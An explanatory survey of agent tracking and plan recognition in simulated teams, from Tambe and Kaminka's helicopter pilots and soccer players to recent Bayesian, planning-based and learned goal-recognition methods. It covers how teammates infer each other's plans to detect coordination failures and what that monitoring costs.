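# Agent tracking in teams: inferring teammates' goals to detect coordination failures, and what the monitoring costs

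## What agent tracking is, and a team that needed it

*RESC* (Tambe and Rosenbloom, 1995) defines agent tracking as monitoring other agents' observable actions and inferring "their unobserved actions, plans, goals and behaviors". An agent, in this literature, is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, such as a robot, a simulated pilot or a person. The inference step is called plan recognition, which means searching a set of plans the agent might be following for those that would explain its observed behaviour. Tambe and Rosenbloom reserved that name for older methods that expected an agent to follow its plan rigidly, step by step, but Tambe's later papers use it for the inference in general.

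Their own example is a duel between two simulated fighter pilots who start fifty miles apart and see each other only on radar. The defending pilot's radar cannot pick up missiles, but it shows the opponent turning onto a collision course, then pointing straight at the defender, then turning 35 degrees away. Pilots often make that last turn just after firing, because it lets them keep guiding the missile while closing the distance more slowly. The defender infers that a missile is in the air and turns side-on to the opponent. This hides its aircraft from the opponent's radar, so the missile loses its guidance and the defender survives.

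Agents may need to track teammates as well as opponents, because messages between teammates can be unreliable, take time, or reveal the team to an enemy. Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich (1996) point out in *Some Challenges in Tracking Agent Teams* that helicopter pilots often restrict their radio traffic to avoid detection. The pilots must then infer what they need to know from how their teammates move. For example, when a team has orders to fly to a holding point, the helicopters keep formation and cannot all be at the point itself, so a pilot works out that the team has arrived by seeing the others hover near it. In soccer, a player who stops to tell a teammate that a pass has gone wrong may waste a chance to score.

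Tambe (1996), in *Teamwork in Real-world, Dynamic Environments*, proposed that an agent should send a message only when the benefit to the team outweighs the cost. When agents don't send messages, their teammates must make up for some of the missing communication by tracking what the team believes. Tracking can also supply information that nobody thought to send. For example, a driver who sees the car in front swerve can infer that there is an obstacle without seeing it.

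### Three pilots and four plans

*Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes a team of three simulated helicopter pilots, one scout and two attackers. The pilots are programs that fly in ModSAF, a commercial battlefield simulator for military training. All three fly in formation to a way-point, a position given in their orders. The attackers land there, and the scout flies on alone to look for the enemy. When it finds the enemy, it radios the attackers, who fly up to join it. Headquarters may also order the helicopters to halt. The team has four plans in all, each labelled with a letter.

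| Plan | When it applies | Scout | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, fly the route | on the way to the way-point | flies | fly |
| W, wait at the point | from the way-point until the scout calls | flies ahead | land and wait |
| H, ordered halt | when headquarters orders a halt | lands | land |
| J, join the scout | once the scout has found the enemy and called | stays in place | fly to the scout |

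(The article describes the scout in J as hovering at low altitude in one passage and landing in another, but in both it has stopped flying forward.) The scout flies in both F and W, and the attackers sit on the ground in both W and H, so observing one helicopter is not always enough to tell which plan its pilot is following.

### Two failures that no pilot noticed

The two failures that Kaminka and Tambe study happened in runs of the simulator. In one, an attacker's sensor failed and its pilot never registered the way-point. The other attacker landed, as W requires, while the one with the failed sensor kept flying forward with the scout, towards the enemy, still carrying out F.

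In a different run, all three pilots detected the way-point. The scout went ahead, found the enemy and radioed the attackers to join it. One attacker did not receive the message and stayed behind indefinitely while the scout and the other attacker continued the mission.

No pilot noticed anything wrong in either run. Each assumed its teammates were coordinating with it because none had sent a message saying otherwise. The missed way-point is the stranger case because, according to Kaminka and Tambe (1998) in *What is Wrong With Us*, the failing attacker had clearly seen its teammate land but drew no conclusion from it. Neither the scout nor the landed attacker reported a problem.

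Human observers, by contrast, quickly spotted such failures. They saw that one attacker had landed while the other was flying on, and they did not need to know which plan the landed helicopter had switched to, or why.

Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from the helicopter simulations and from simulated robot soccer. By their preliminary count, more than 30% of the failures were coordination failures, meaning that team members violated a relation that should have held among them. A large share of the failures may well have been faults that leave a team in full agreement, which comparing teammates' plans would not detect.

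The designers first wrote a special coordination rule for each failure as it turned up. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists some of the failures that appeared as the missions grew. A company commander flew home alone and left the other helicopters at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders before the others did and set off by itself. New failures kept appearing, and rules about scouting could not be reused for a soccer team. Constant radio contact would not have solved the problem either, because the pilots were in hostile territory, the volume of messages would have been prohibitive, and in some of the failures the radio itself had broken down.

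### Plans within plans

The pilots' design explains why neither attacker had evidence of a fault in its own behavior. Each pilot has a plan hierarchy, a tree in which general plans branch into more specific ones. The root is the plan to execute the mission. Its branches are F, W, H and J, and each of those branches into the ways of carrying it out. Every plan has selection conditions, which must hold before the agent starts it, and termination conditions, which end it. At any moment a pilot is executing a single path from the root to a leaf. On the way to the way-point, for example, the path runs from the mission through F to a particular method of flying, such as flying at low level.

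F ends when the pilot sees the enemy, detects the way-point or receives an order to halt. W starts when the pilot detects the way-point and ends when the scout's message arrives. The attacker with the failed sensor had seen no enemy, detected no way-point and received no order, so it flew on, as its program prescribed. The attacker that missed the radio call was stuck one step later in the mission, waiting in W for a message it never received. Their teammates' actions showed that the plans were out of date, but neither pilot used that evidence.

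A team plan in the tree is one that all members must execute together, so any disagreement over it is a failure. The mission itself and plans F, W, H and J are all team plans. Members can behave differently while executing the same team plan. Under W, for example, the scout flies while the attackers wait on the ground. An individual plan is one that a member chooses for itself in service of a team plan, and it may differ from what teammates choose. Under W, an attacker's waiting on the ground and the scout's method of flying are both individual plans.

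The first version of the helicopter pilots lacked this distinction. Each pilot's tree held only its own activities and did not show that engaging the enemy was a joint activity while hiding behind a ridge was a private one. Tambe fixed this by representing team plans explicitly, which also changed when a plan counts as finished. In an exercise in October 1995, pilots at the back of a formation concluded that they had not reached a way-point that the leader had already reached. If flying there is a team plan, the plan is finished when the team arrives, and each helicopter need not arrive separately.

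### Mutual belief, in theory and over the radio

The requirement that everyone execute the same team plan comes from theories of teamwork that predate these pilots. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, asked how a team differs from a set of coordinated individuals. Driving in a convoy is teamwork, but driving in ordinary traffic is not, even though those drivers coordinate by following signs and rules. In their convoy example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each driver intends to do their part and knows that the other intends to do theirs.

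This is not enough. If A realises that A does not know where B lives, A will think the plan is hopeless, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding off. Considerate drivers can also fail, because each can misread the other. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way. Even if A would stop too, B may not realise this, and may keep driving a faulty car for fear that A would misunderstand if B pulled over.

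The remedy rests on mutual belief, which means that everyone believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Levesque and colleagues say that two agents are jointly committed to a goal when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that the goal is not yet achieved.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want it achieved.
3. Until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved or impossible, or that the reason for it has gone, they go on mutually believing the following of each other: each either still pursues the goal or, having privately found it achieved or impossible, is trying to make that mutually believed.

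A joint intention is a commitment of this kind to perform an action together, with the members mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. The third condition keeps the convoy together, because a member who privately learns that the goal is finished may stop pursuing it but must then tell the others. By this standard, the pilots who detected the way-point had to tell the third pilot that F was over, and the scout that called the attackers forward had to make sure both of them got the message.

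SharedPlans, the other main theory, builds a group's plan out of its members' beliefs and intentions, without a joint attitude of this kind. It still requires mutual belief in the recipe, the set of steps by which the group will act. Grosz and Kraus (1996) illustrate the theory in *Collaborative plans for complex group action* with Kate and Dan, who are making dinner. Kate makes the appetizer and Dan the lasagna. These dishes correspond to individual plans, and neither cook needs to know the details of the other's cooking as long as they do not both want the same pan at the same time. They make the dessert together, which corresponds to a team plan, and both must know how they will make it.

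Agents cannot always reach the right mutual belief when messages are unreliable, though Levesque and colleagues assumed for simplicity that they eventually can. In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) proved a related result about common knowledge, the counterpart of mutual belief in which everyone knows a fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If no message is sure to arrive, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so without any messages. For example, a radio call cannot make it common knowledge that the scout has found the enemy, though a shared clock can still make it common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

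The best-known consequence concerns two generals who will attack only if they are sure to attack together, and who will not attack if no message gets through. If their messages can be lost, no correct procedure ever lets them attack. Each confirmation would need its own confirmation, and according to *Common knowledge revisited*, every participant would have to learn infinitely many new facts.

Working teams therefore settle for less. The helicopter pilots ran on STEAM, Tambe's general program for teamwork, which arranges joint intentions in a hierarchy similar to that of SharedPlans. In principle STEAM keeps all members' team plans identical, but the pilots also limited their messages for security or efficiency. Kaminka and Tambe give the example of agents who assume that a landmark within everyone's visual range is visible to everyone, and so do not mention it. If one pilot's sensor fails,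 the pilots end up disagreeing about the team plan, and no message reveals it. Tracking lets the team notice the disagreement, because the helicopters' movements remain visible even when no one sends a message.

Several plans may fit the same movements, so a pilot relying on agent tracking needs a way to choose among them. The pilot also needs to know which differences between plans are failures, and how often tracking will miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The team has to decide who watches whom, what to do when someone detects a failure, and when to ask over the radio instead of looking again. All of this takes time and computation away from flying the helicopter, which limits how much watching is worthwhile. Teams of language-model agents face the same questions, because their members also act on separate, partial views of a shared task, and every message takes time and computation.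 Recent surveys such as *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026) discuss methods for inferring other agents' intentions from their actions.

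## Inferring a teammate's plan from its actions

A pilot that sees an attacker on the ground cannot yet tell whether the attacker is waiting at the way-point or obeying an order to halt. Plan-recognition programs differ mainly in how they deal with this ambiguity. Some choose one plan immediately and replace it if later actions contradict it. Others keep every plan that fits the actions seen so far, or give each one a probability.

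### Committing to one plan and repairing it

The simulated fighter pilots that Tambe and Rosenbloom built track their opponents with RESC, short for "real-time situated commitments". Each pilot has a program that chooses manoeuvres to suit the situation. To track an opponent, the pilot runs a copy of that program from the opponent's side, with the opponent's heading and range as input. The copy also needs facts that radar does not show, such as which missiles the opponent carries and whether it has detected the pilot, so the pilot has to guess them. The pilot then compares the manoeuvres the copy predicts with the radar picture.

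In the missile duel described earlier, the defender's copy follows a path of plans from the general to the specific: carry out the mission, intercept, use a missile, make the final manoeuvre before firing, point at the target, turn. The last plan predicts that the opponent will turn towards the defender, and when it does, the defender keeps the whole path. Once the opponent's nose points straight at the defender, the copy moves on to pressing the fire button. Radar cannot confirm this, so the defender records a possible missile with a low likelihood. The copy then predicts the 35-degree turn that pilots often make after firing. When the opponent makes it, the defender raises the missile's likelihood to high and starts to evade.

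The opponent's turn towards the defender was ambiguous. It could have been the start of a 180-degree turn for home, or a bend in the flight plan of a pilot that had not noticed the defender. RESC uses a few rules of thumb to pick one interpretation instead of exploring the alternatives in parallel. One rule is to assume the more harmful plan, so the defender reads the turn as an interception. The pilots apply this rule sparingly, because a pilot that always assumed the worst could only run away. RESC also skips plans that the observed movement rules out, and it ignores small deviations in heading that make no difference to the defender.

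The defender can also turn 15 or 20 degrees to test whether the opponent's radar has detected it. If the opponent turns too, to stay on a collision course, its radar must have detected the defender. Such tests can interfere with the defender's own attack, so the pilots use only a fixed set of test manoeuvres that human experts supplied.

RESC detects a wrong commitment when its prediction fails. Suppose the opponent turns towards the defender but keeps turning, because it is running away. RESC then drops plans from the bottom of the path upwards and tries alternatives until one predicts what the opponent is doing now. In this case it has to go up to "intercept", which it replaces with "run away". Tambe and Rosenbloom call this single-state backtracking, because RESC tests the alternatives only against the present situation and never reconsiders what the opponent might have been doing when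 the turn began. Searching past moments would mean examining many more combinations while the aircraft kept moving.

The drawback is that RESC can keep a conclusion after correcting the mistake that produced it. An opponent turning side-on to the defender looks at first like one that has just fired, so the defender may infer a missile. When the turn continues and the prediction fails, RESC corrects the plan but still assumes a missile, since the defender cannot tell whether the opponent fired before turning. This does no harm here, because an aircraft flying side-on cannot guide its missile anyway, but keeping such an assumption might do harm in other settings.

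In the simulated combats, at most 17% of the plans the pilot ran for tracking were involved in a failed prediction, and the pilot recovered in time to respond. The number of opponents caused more trouble. Against four, the pilot could not keep up with everyone's actions and was shot down.

### One model for a whole team

Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich addressed this overload with RESCteam, which runs a single model of a whole team. In their example, four fighters approach the defender, then split into two pairs, which turn left and right to trap it in a pincer. Separate models of the four pilots would predict four turns but not the pincer, because no pilot carries it out alone. The team model has a pincer plan with two roles, one for each arm, and a subteam must fill each role. To save computation, RESCteam treats the position and heading of one prominently placed member as those of its whole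 team or subteam.

Tracking then proceeds in three steps:

1. Pick a path of team plans and predict the team's movement from it. If several plans fit, prefer those with as many roles as there are subteams, and use rules of thumb to choose among the rest.
2. Compare the prediction with the movement, and the roles with the subteams. The roles fail to fit if there are too many subteams, too few, or the right number in the wrong roles.
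3. After a failure, replace plans from the bottom of the path upwards, as RESC does. If only one subteam deviates, take it out of its role and repair only its part of the path.

When the four fighters split into two pairs, the defender is tracking them under a plan that has only one role. That plan can't account for two subteams, so it fails, and RESCteam infers a pincer instead. If one pair is the left arm of the pincer, the other must be the right arm.

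In this scenario, a pilot with a team model spent 18% of its time on tracking, compared with 71% for a pilot that modelled each opponent separately. The pilot with separate models still ran out of time before it could detect the pincer. It also spent 28% of its time deciding on its own manoeuvres, compared with 7% for the pilot with the team model, because it kept readjusting them in response to wrong readings. Tambe (1996), in *Tracking Dynamic Team Activity*, narrowed the search further by treating parts of tracking as constraint problems, where settling one part rules out options for others, and by favouring interpretations with the lowest cost.

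RESCteam saves this much because it assumes that the team is acting together. Tambe and Brodersohn-Ostrovich restrict it to teams whose members do not act selfishly and whose membership is known or easy to see. The assumption is reasonable for tracking enemy fighters but awkward for a pilot looking for coordination failures in its own team, because a pilot that infers one attacker's plan from the other's can overlook the disagreement it needs to find.

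In one such case from Kaminka and Tambe's 1998 tests, a scout that had itself missed the way-point watched one attacker land while the other flew on. RESCteam could not determine whether the team as a whole was on F or W, but it inferred that the two attackers were on different plans. That was enough to detect a failure but not to explain it.

### Storing the common plans once

Kaminka and Tambe's technique, model sharing, keeps the efficiency of a single team model while still allowing for disagreement among teammates. It relies on the rule that all members must be executing the same team plans. A pilot with two teammates therefore stores each current team plan once for all three of them, and keeps separate copies only of individual plans. If one teammate's actions imply a different team plan, the pilot splits the shared copy at the level where the plans diverge and tracks the branches separately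 from there.

In a team of three, a pilot tracked 57 plans during a typical mission without sharing and 34 with sharing, a reduction of about 40% that Kaminka and Tambe call two-fold. They counted plans and did not time the computation.

By a rough calculation, the saving would grow with the team. Suppose that each of three pilots runs *t* team plans and *i* individual plans. The watcher then tracks 3*t* + 3*i* plans without sharing and *t* + 3*i* with it. The counts of 57 and 34 imply about eleven or twelve team plans and seven or eight individual ones per pilot. With the same mix, a team of ten would save about 55%. The saving could never exceed about 60%, the share of team plans in the total, because each new teammate adds its own individual plans.

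### Keeping every plan that fits

RESL (real-time situated least-commitments), the method Kaminka and Tambe used in their later work, postpones the choice that RESC makes immediately. For each teammate, it starts with the complete tree of plans, all marked as non-matching. Plans with visible actions have expectations, such as forward flight at a certain speed and altitude. RESL compares these expectations with what the teammate is doing, marks the plans that match, and passes the marks up the tree. If none of a plan's branches match, the plan doesn't match either. The paths marked as matching from root to leaf are the hypotheses for that teammate.

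Just after all three helicopters have correctly detected the way-point, the scout flies ahead at low level, which fits both F and W. The two attackers sit on the ground, which fits both W and H. An outside observer running RESL therefore has two hypotheses for each helicopter and eight combinations for the team. An attacker monitoring the team knows its own plan, so it has only four combinations to consider.

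RESL stores the hypotheses for each teammate separately instead of listing every combination, so the number of hypotheses grows in proportion to the size of the team. With ten teammates and two hypotheses for each, it would store 20 hypotheses instead of 1,024 combinations. Drawing a conclusion about the whole team also requires a rule for choosing among the combinations.

Unlike RESC, RESL cannot discard the right plan just because another looked more likely at the time, but it does not rank the plans it keeps. Halts ordered by headquarters may be much less common than arrivals at a way-point, but RESL marks W and H the same way unless the designer adds outside knowledge to prune them.

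### Weighing the plans by Bayes' rule

Probabilities can express the difference between a common plan and a rare one. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a plan after the watcher has seen an action:

$$P(\text{plan} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{plan})\,P(\text{plan})}{\sum_{\text{plans}} P(\text{action} \mid \text{plan})\,P(\text{plan})}$$

*P*(plan) is the prior, the probability of the plan before the observation. *P*(action | plan) is the likelihood, the chance of seeing this action from a teammate following that plan. The result is the posterior.

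Suppose the watcher is the attacker with the failed sensor. It is still on F, and it sees the other attacker land. It has had no sign of trouble, so it starts out 90% sure that its teammate is on F too. An attacker on W or H will almost certainly land. One on F might land for some unrelated reason, such as engine trouble, but rarely does. (The numbers are invented for illustration, and J is left out because the scout has not called.)

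| Plan | Prior | Chance of landing | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, fly the route | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.167 |
| W, wait at the point | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.081 | 0.750 |
| H, ordered halt | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.108 | 1.000 |

The probability that the teammate has left F is 0.750 + 0.083, or 5/6. The watcher can be fairly confident that the two of them are on different plans, though it is less sure which plan the teammate has adopted. W is still nine times as likely as H after the landing, because a landing is equally likely under both plans. The scout's behaviour would better distinguish W from H, since a scout flies ahead under W and lands under H.

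The result depends heavily on the table's 2% chance that attackers on F land. If that chance were 10%, the posterior for F would be 0.5, and the landing would leave the watcher undecided. If it were zero, F would be ruled out, as it is in RESL, and W and H would have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Watching the helicopter for longer adds little. Once it has landed, it will probably stay on the ground for a while whatever the reason, and an observation that is equally likely under every plan leaves the probabilities unchanged.

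*Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cooks with a partner in the game Overcooked. A language model plans for the agent, while a separate Bayesian module estimates which skill the partner is currently carrying out. A skill is a stretch of behaviour with one purpose. The prior comes from counting the skills the partner seems to have completed so far, with one added to each count so that no skill starts at zero. The likelihood comes from the agent's own controller, and is the probability that the agent would make the observed movement if it were carrying out that skill itself.

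The agent also checks whether the partner's latest action contradicts its current estimate, and it must do this before updating the estimate. In the helicopter example, the watcher's estimate before the landing is F, under which a landing has a probability of only 0.02, so the landing clearly contradicts it. The update changes the estimate to W, which predicts a landing, so a check made afterward would find no contradiction.

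The agent drops its own skill and replans only when a stable, confident estimate is contradicted. Simpler rules, such as replanning at regular intervals, could score similarly in the game, but only by replanning more than 100 times per episode, at least ten times as often as the Bayesian agent.

### Working out what a teammate would do

Recent research mostly concerns goal recognition, which means inferring an agent's goal but not the steps it will take to reach it. All the helicopter plans serve the same mission, so a program could recognise the mission correctly and still miss that one pilot is following F and another W. To detect such a coordination failure, the program would have to treat the aim of each team plan as a separate candidate goal.

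Some methods don't use a library of plans. The designer describes the available actions and their effects, and a planner (a program that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal) finds ways to reach each candidate goal. The less efficient the observed actions would be for reaching a goal, the more they count against it. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) uses a score of this kind.

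*An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, by Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith, extends the idea to several agents and unreliable observations. Their planner searches for plans that explain the observations. It may discard an observation as a sensor error or assume an action that nobody saw, but each such step adds a penalty to the plan's duration. They use the plans' total durations to estimate the probability of each plan and goal.

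Another shortcut looks for landmarks, which *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) defines as actions that any agent pursuing a goal must eventually take. Earlier benchmarks contained only one plan for each goal. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five plans for each goal, hid some of the actions, and found that a leading landmark method did worse than the earlier benchmarks had suggested. In one example, the method had to identify which of four arrangements of lettered blocks was the goal, with half of the actions hidden. It was right for only one of the five plans.

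Over the whole benchmark, with 10% of the actions visible, precision (the share of selected goals that were right) was 81% with no consistency requirement and 13% when the answer had to be right on all five plans. With every action visible, the same requirement lowered precision only from 95% to 93%.

### Learning a teammate's habits

Planners and many learned recognisers assume that the watched agent takes an efficient route to its goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. A person leaves home for either a grocery store to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Walking east then north to the store is as fast as walking north then east, but the person always goes north first because that way leads through a park. If they set off to the east, a recogniser that considers only efficiency rates both destinations as equally likely,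 although someone who knew the person's habits would guess the workplace.

GRAIL learns such habits from recordings. For each candidate goal, it trains a policy, a function from situations to actions, to imitate how the agent behaved when pursuing that goal. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the actions observed so far. In a grid world modelled on the park example, with two goals and the first 20–40% of the path visible, GRAIL identified the correct goal every time. A method that learned efficient routes by trial and error had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.3–0.5 out of 1.

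The advantage was smaller and less consistent when Elhadad and colleagues tested agents that made pointless turns before each move, and agents that took the shortest path. The table gives average F1 scores with six candidate goals. "Direct copying" trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. "Adversarial imitation" trains it until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the recordings.

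| Watched agent | Share of path seen | Trial and error | Direct copying | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes pointless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Makes pointless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Takes the shortest path | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Takes the shortest path | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Direct copying did best against the agent with pointless turns once it had seen 30% of the path, but it was the weakest method against the efficient agent. The scores also varied a good deal between runs. The great advantage of direct copying is that it needed only seven recordings per goal in the grid world and about five seconds of training, compared with about 300 seconds for learning by trial and error.

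GRAIL still needs a new policy for every new goal. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, tried training one policy that takes the goal as an input and so covers all the goals in an environment. In a simulated four-room maze, it came close to the best possible performance after about two million training updates. A policy for a single goal reached that level after 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run, but had not succeeded after two million in another. These preliminary results cover only training, in one maze.

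Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply a single learned policy to a harder problem, in which the watcher does not know who is on whose team. Given a candidate team and goal, the policy outputs the probability of each action. The watcher scores each combination of team and goal by adding up the logarithms of these probabilities over the observed actions. If all combinations are equally likely beforehand, this ranks them essentially as Bayes' rule would.

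The test used four agents in two teams of two, with each team building a stack from its own seven blocks. Each team had 1,092 possible goals, and there were six ways to assign the agents to teams, which makes 7,154,784 combinations. Because a combination's score is the sum of the two teams' scores, the program can score each team's goals separately and discard any assignment whose best possible total is too low. It had to assemble only 10 complete combinations at the last step. This made it 2.43 to 2.91 times faster than an exhaustive search, and it returned the same top-ranked answer.

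The program's final answer was correct in all conditions, even when 20% of the steps were random. However, the test had only five recorded runs at each noise level, and the program observed every action. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average but both goals only after 6.4 to 7.2 steps, and the runs averaged 7.0 to 8.4 steps. A teammate would therefore have little time to react before the teams achieved their goals.

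Early recognition is hard because paths to different goals often begin the same way. Anschel and Keren (2026) argue in *WoRD* that a watcher should stay undecided while the paths look alike, and that many methods don't. Some trackers keep one simple motion estimate per goal and can lock onto whichever goal fits the early, noisy measurements slightly better. Classifiers learn to put all the probability on one label, even when the observations support several.

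WoRD uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case the paths that agents take to given goals. For each candidate goal, it generates a path that fits the observations so far, then uses Bayes' rule to compare the goals. Anschel and Keren tested it on simulated robots, pedestrians at real intersections and vehicles at roundabouts. It treated several goals as possible while the movement was ambiguous, whereas the other kinds of tracker settled on one goal or became overconfident.

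This is an argument against committing early, as RESC does, though RESC can at least abandon a wrong choice. A fighter pilot with a missile on the way may also have to act before the evidence is clear. The pilot could still keep track of each plan's probability and respond to the most dangerous plan, if there is time to compute the probabilities.

### When the watcher's model is wrong

All these methods choose from candidates that the designer supplies, either as a list of plans or goals or as actions from which a planner can build them. If a helicopter does something that no plan in the library includes, such as a steep climb, RESL finds no match and RESC runs out of alternatives, so the watcher learns that something is odd. With Bayes' rule, the watcher gets no such warning, because the posteriors always add up to 1 and the plan that best explains the climb can get a high probability even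 if it explains it poorly. The designer can guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of these", or by checking, as Goel and colleagues do, how well the current estimate explains the latest action. Assuming a known list is safer for teammates than for opponents, since team members normally share the same library of team plans.

The methods also work only when actions look different under different plans. Watching the scout alone cannot distinguish F from W while it flies the same way under both. Hidden actions make this harder, as the landmark tests showed, and a watcher that treats a missing observation as evidence may draw the wrong conclusion. Shvo and colleagues allow for missing observations, but their penalties only help the planner choose among explanations and cannot restore the lost information.

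The remaining assumption is that the teammate behaves as the watcher would, or as in the recordings the watcher learned from. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lists using one's own policy to predict a partner among the simplest ways to model it. RESC works this way, which suits pilots that run the same program. Tambe and Rosenbloom's pilot generally tracked opponents of a different design well, but its tracking failed in one scenario where it had badly misjudged what the opponent's missiles could do.

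Even identical programs will act differently if they have different information, as the attacker with the failed sensor did. A watcher that models this teammate using its own knowledge will wrongly predict a landing. Goel and colleagues' agent also substitutes its own knowledge for its partner's, since it cannot see what its partner sees. Shvo and colleagues go further and assume that all agents have the same complete knowledge of the world, which rules out the cause of the pilots' failure. RESC keeps a separate record of what the other pilot may have detected, so a watcher can suppose that its teammate has not noticed the way-point, and its model will then predict what the attacker did.

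## When a difference between plans is a failure

Once a pilot has inferred a teammate's plan, it can compare that plan with its own. For example, the attacker with the failed sensor flies on while the other attacker sits on the ground. The flying pilot starts at the top of the two plan trees, where both pilots are carrying out the mission, and finds no difference. One level down, its own plan is F and its teammate's is W. Both are team plans, so the difference means coordination has broken down, and the comparison can stop. Further down, one pilot has chosen a way of flying and the other has chosen to wait, but only because their team plans differ.

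Kaminka and Tambe's pilots compare plan trees, which are compact and determine what each pilot does next. Comparing movements would be simpler, but under W the scout flies while the attackers land, so a pilot that compared movements would report a failure whenever the team carried out W correctly. Beliefs are too numerous to compare, and most differences between two pilots' beliefs are harmless. Kaminka and Bowling point out in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* that teammates of different designs can have different trees, as long as they share the team plans.

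### From social psychology to an algorithm

The idea comes from the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) begins with the hypothesis that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. Kaminka and Tambe worked from a summary by Allen Newell, whose Soar architecture runs the pilots. In Newell's version, agents compare themselves with others when they cannot evaluate themselves objectively, and they do so less as the others become less like them.

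For the pilots, objective evaluation means the checks that the designer writes, such as a rule that tests whether the way-point has been reached. This rule is useless if the sensor fails. The same problem affects the model of itself that some designers give an agent, which uses the agent's sensor readings to work out what it should be doing. Without any sign of the way-point, the model's output will also be to fly on. The pilot can still notice that something may be wrong by seeing that a teammate has landed, but only if the sensors that show its teammates are reliable.

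The pilots compare themselves only with teammates, who share their goals and have no reason to deceive them. An enemy might deliberately mislead them.

Kaminka and Tambe, in *Social Comparison for Failure Detection and Recovery*, turned the theory into an algorithm with two main steps:

1. **Find-Difference** goes down the two plan trees level by level and returns the first difference. If one path is longer than the other, that also counts as a difference. If the two paths match all the way down, the pilot has found no failure.
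2. **Similarity** estimates how certain it is that the difference is a failure. For team plans, the certainty is at its maximum. For individual plans, it starts at a default value, which rises if the two agents have the same role and falls if they don't. It then rises or falls in the same way depending on whether they have the same status, such as military rank.

The designer has to choose the default value and the size of the adjustments for each application. Any certainty above zero counts as a possible failure, so the pilot needs a way to handle weak hints. In the 1997 version, it combined them with warnings from two other detectors: the designer's checks and a program that noticed when the pilot had been idle for unreasonably long. Each warning had a weight *W*, for its importance, and a certainty *C*. For *k* warnings of the same kind, the alarm level was

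$$A = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_j C_j$$

The pilot investigated when *A* passed a threshold. Several weak hints could therefore prompt an investigation that none of them would have prompted alone.

### Why a difference in team plans counts as certain

Joint-intention theory requires a team to reach mutual belief before starting or ending a team plan. If teams always did this, no two members could ever be on different team plans. Kaminka and Tambe therefore treat any such difference as definitely a failure, whatever caused it.

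The two attackers ended up on different plans even though each had followed the theory. The one that landed assumed that everyone had seen the way-point, and the theory did not allow the other to abandon F on its own.

The difference doesn't reveal which pilot is mistaken. One simple rule is to side with the majority. Kaminka and Tambe found this quite useful in early experiments, but acknowledge in *Towards Social Comparison for Failure Detection* (1997) that it has clear limitations. In a team of three, it gives the wrong answer whenever two sensors fail.

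The watcher doesn't need to identify its teammate's new plan either. Kaminka and Tambe note in *I’m OK, You’re OK, We’re OK* that the flying attacker can detect the failure without knowing whether its landed teammate is executing plan W or H.

"Certain" describes the comparison, and the inferred plan may still be wrong. If the plan library has no emergency landings, an attacker that lands with engine trouble while still on F will appear to have left F. The designer may also have marked a plan as a team plan when the members do not need to agree on it.

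Members of a healthy team will also disagree for a moment when they change plans, because they don't all switch at once. Kaminka and Tambe measured these gaps in simulated soccer games of 6,000 time steps. Even groups of players that could message each other took about four to seven steps, on average, to agree again after one of them changed plans. An agent that raised an alarm immediately would often interrupt its teammates over a difference that was about to disappear, so it would make sense to wait briefly.

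### Teammates that are supposed to differ

Kaminka and Tambe's soccer team has eleven players in four groups: attackers, midfielders, defenders, and a goalkeeping group (the goalkeeper and two close defenders). All eleven must agree on whether play is on or interrupted. During an interruption, the players stand still in fixed positions, so a player that misses the referee's call and keeps running disagrees with the whole team. When play is on, each group has its own team plan, so an attacker and a defender should be on different plans, but two defenders should be on the same one.

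The watcher therefore has to know who belongs to which group. Some programs, such as RESCteam, infer this from behaviour, but that is risky when the failure involves group membership. Kaminka and Tambe's players sometimes left their group by accident after a communication failure and took up another group's plan. A watcher that assigned groups by behaviour would take a defender playing as an attacker for an attacker and miss the failure. Kaminka (2008), in *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, avoids this by giving the watcher the groups in advance.

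Sometimes teammates fail by doing the same thing. When the helicopters engage an enemy, each hides behind a hill or trees, rises into view, fires and hides again. In some versions of this plan, no two helicopters may fire at the same time, but they sometimes rise together anyway because they limit their radio traffic. Kaminka and Tambe call this kind of rule mutual exclusion. A similar rule applies to Grosz and Kraus's cooks when both need the same pan. The watcher can compare the plan trees as before, but it reports a failure when the plans match.

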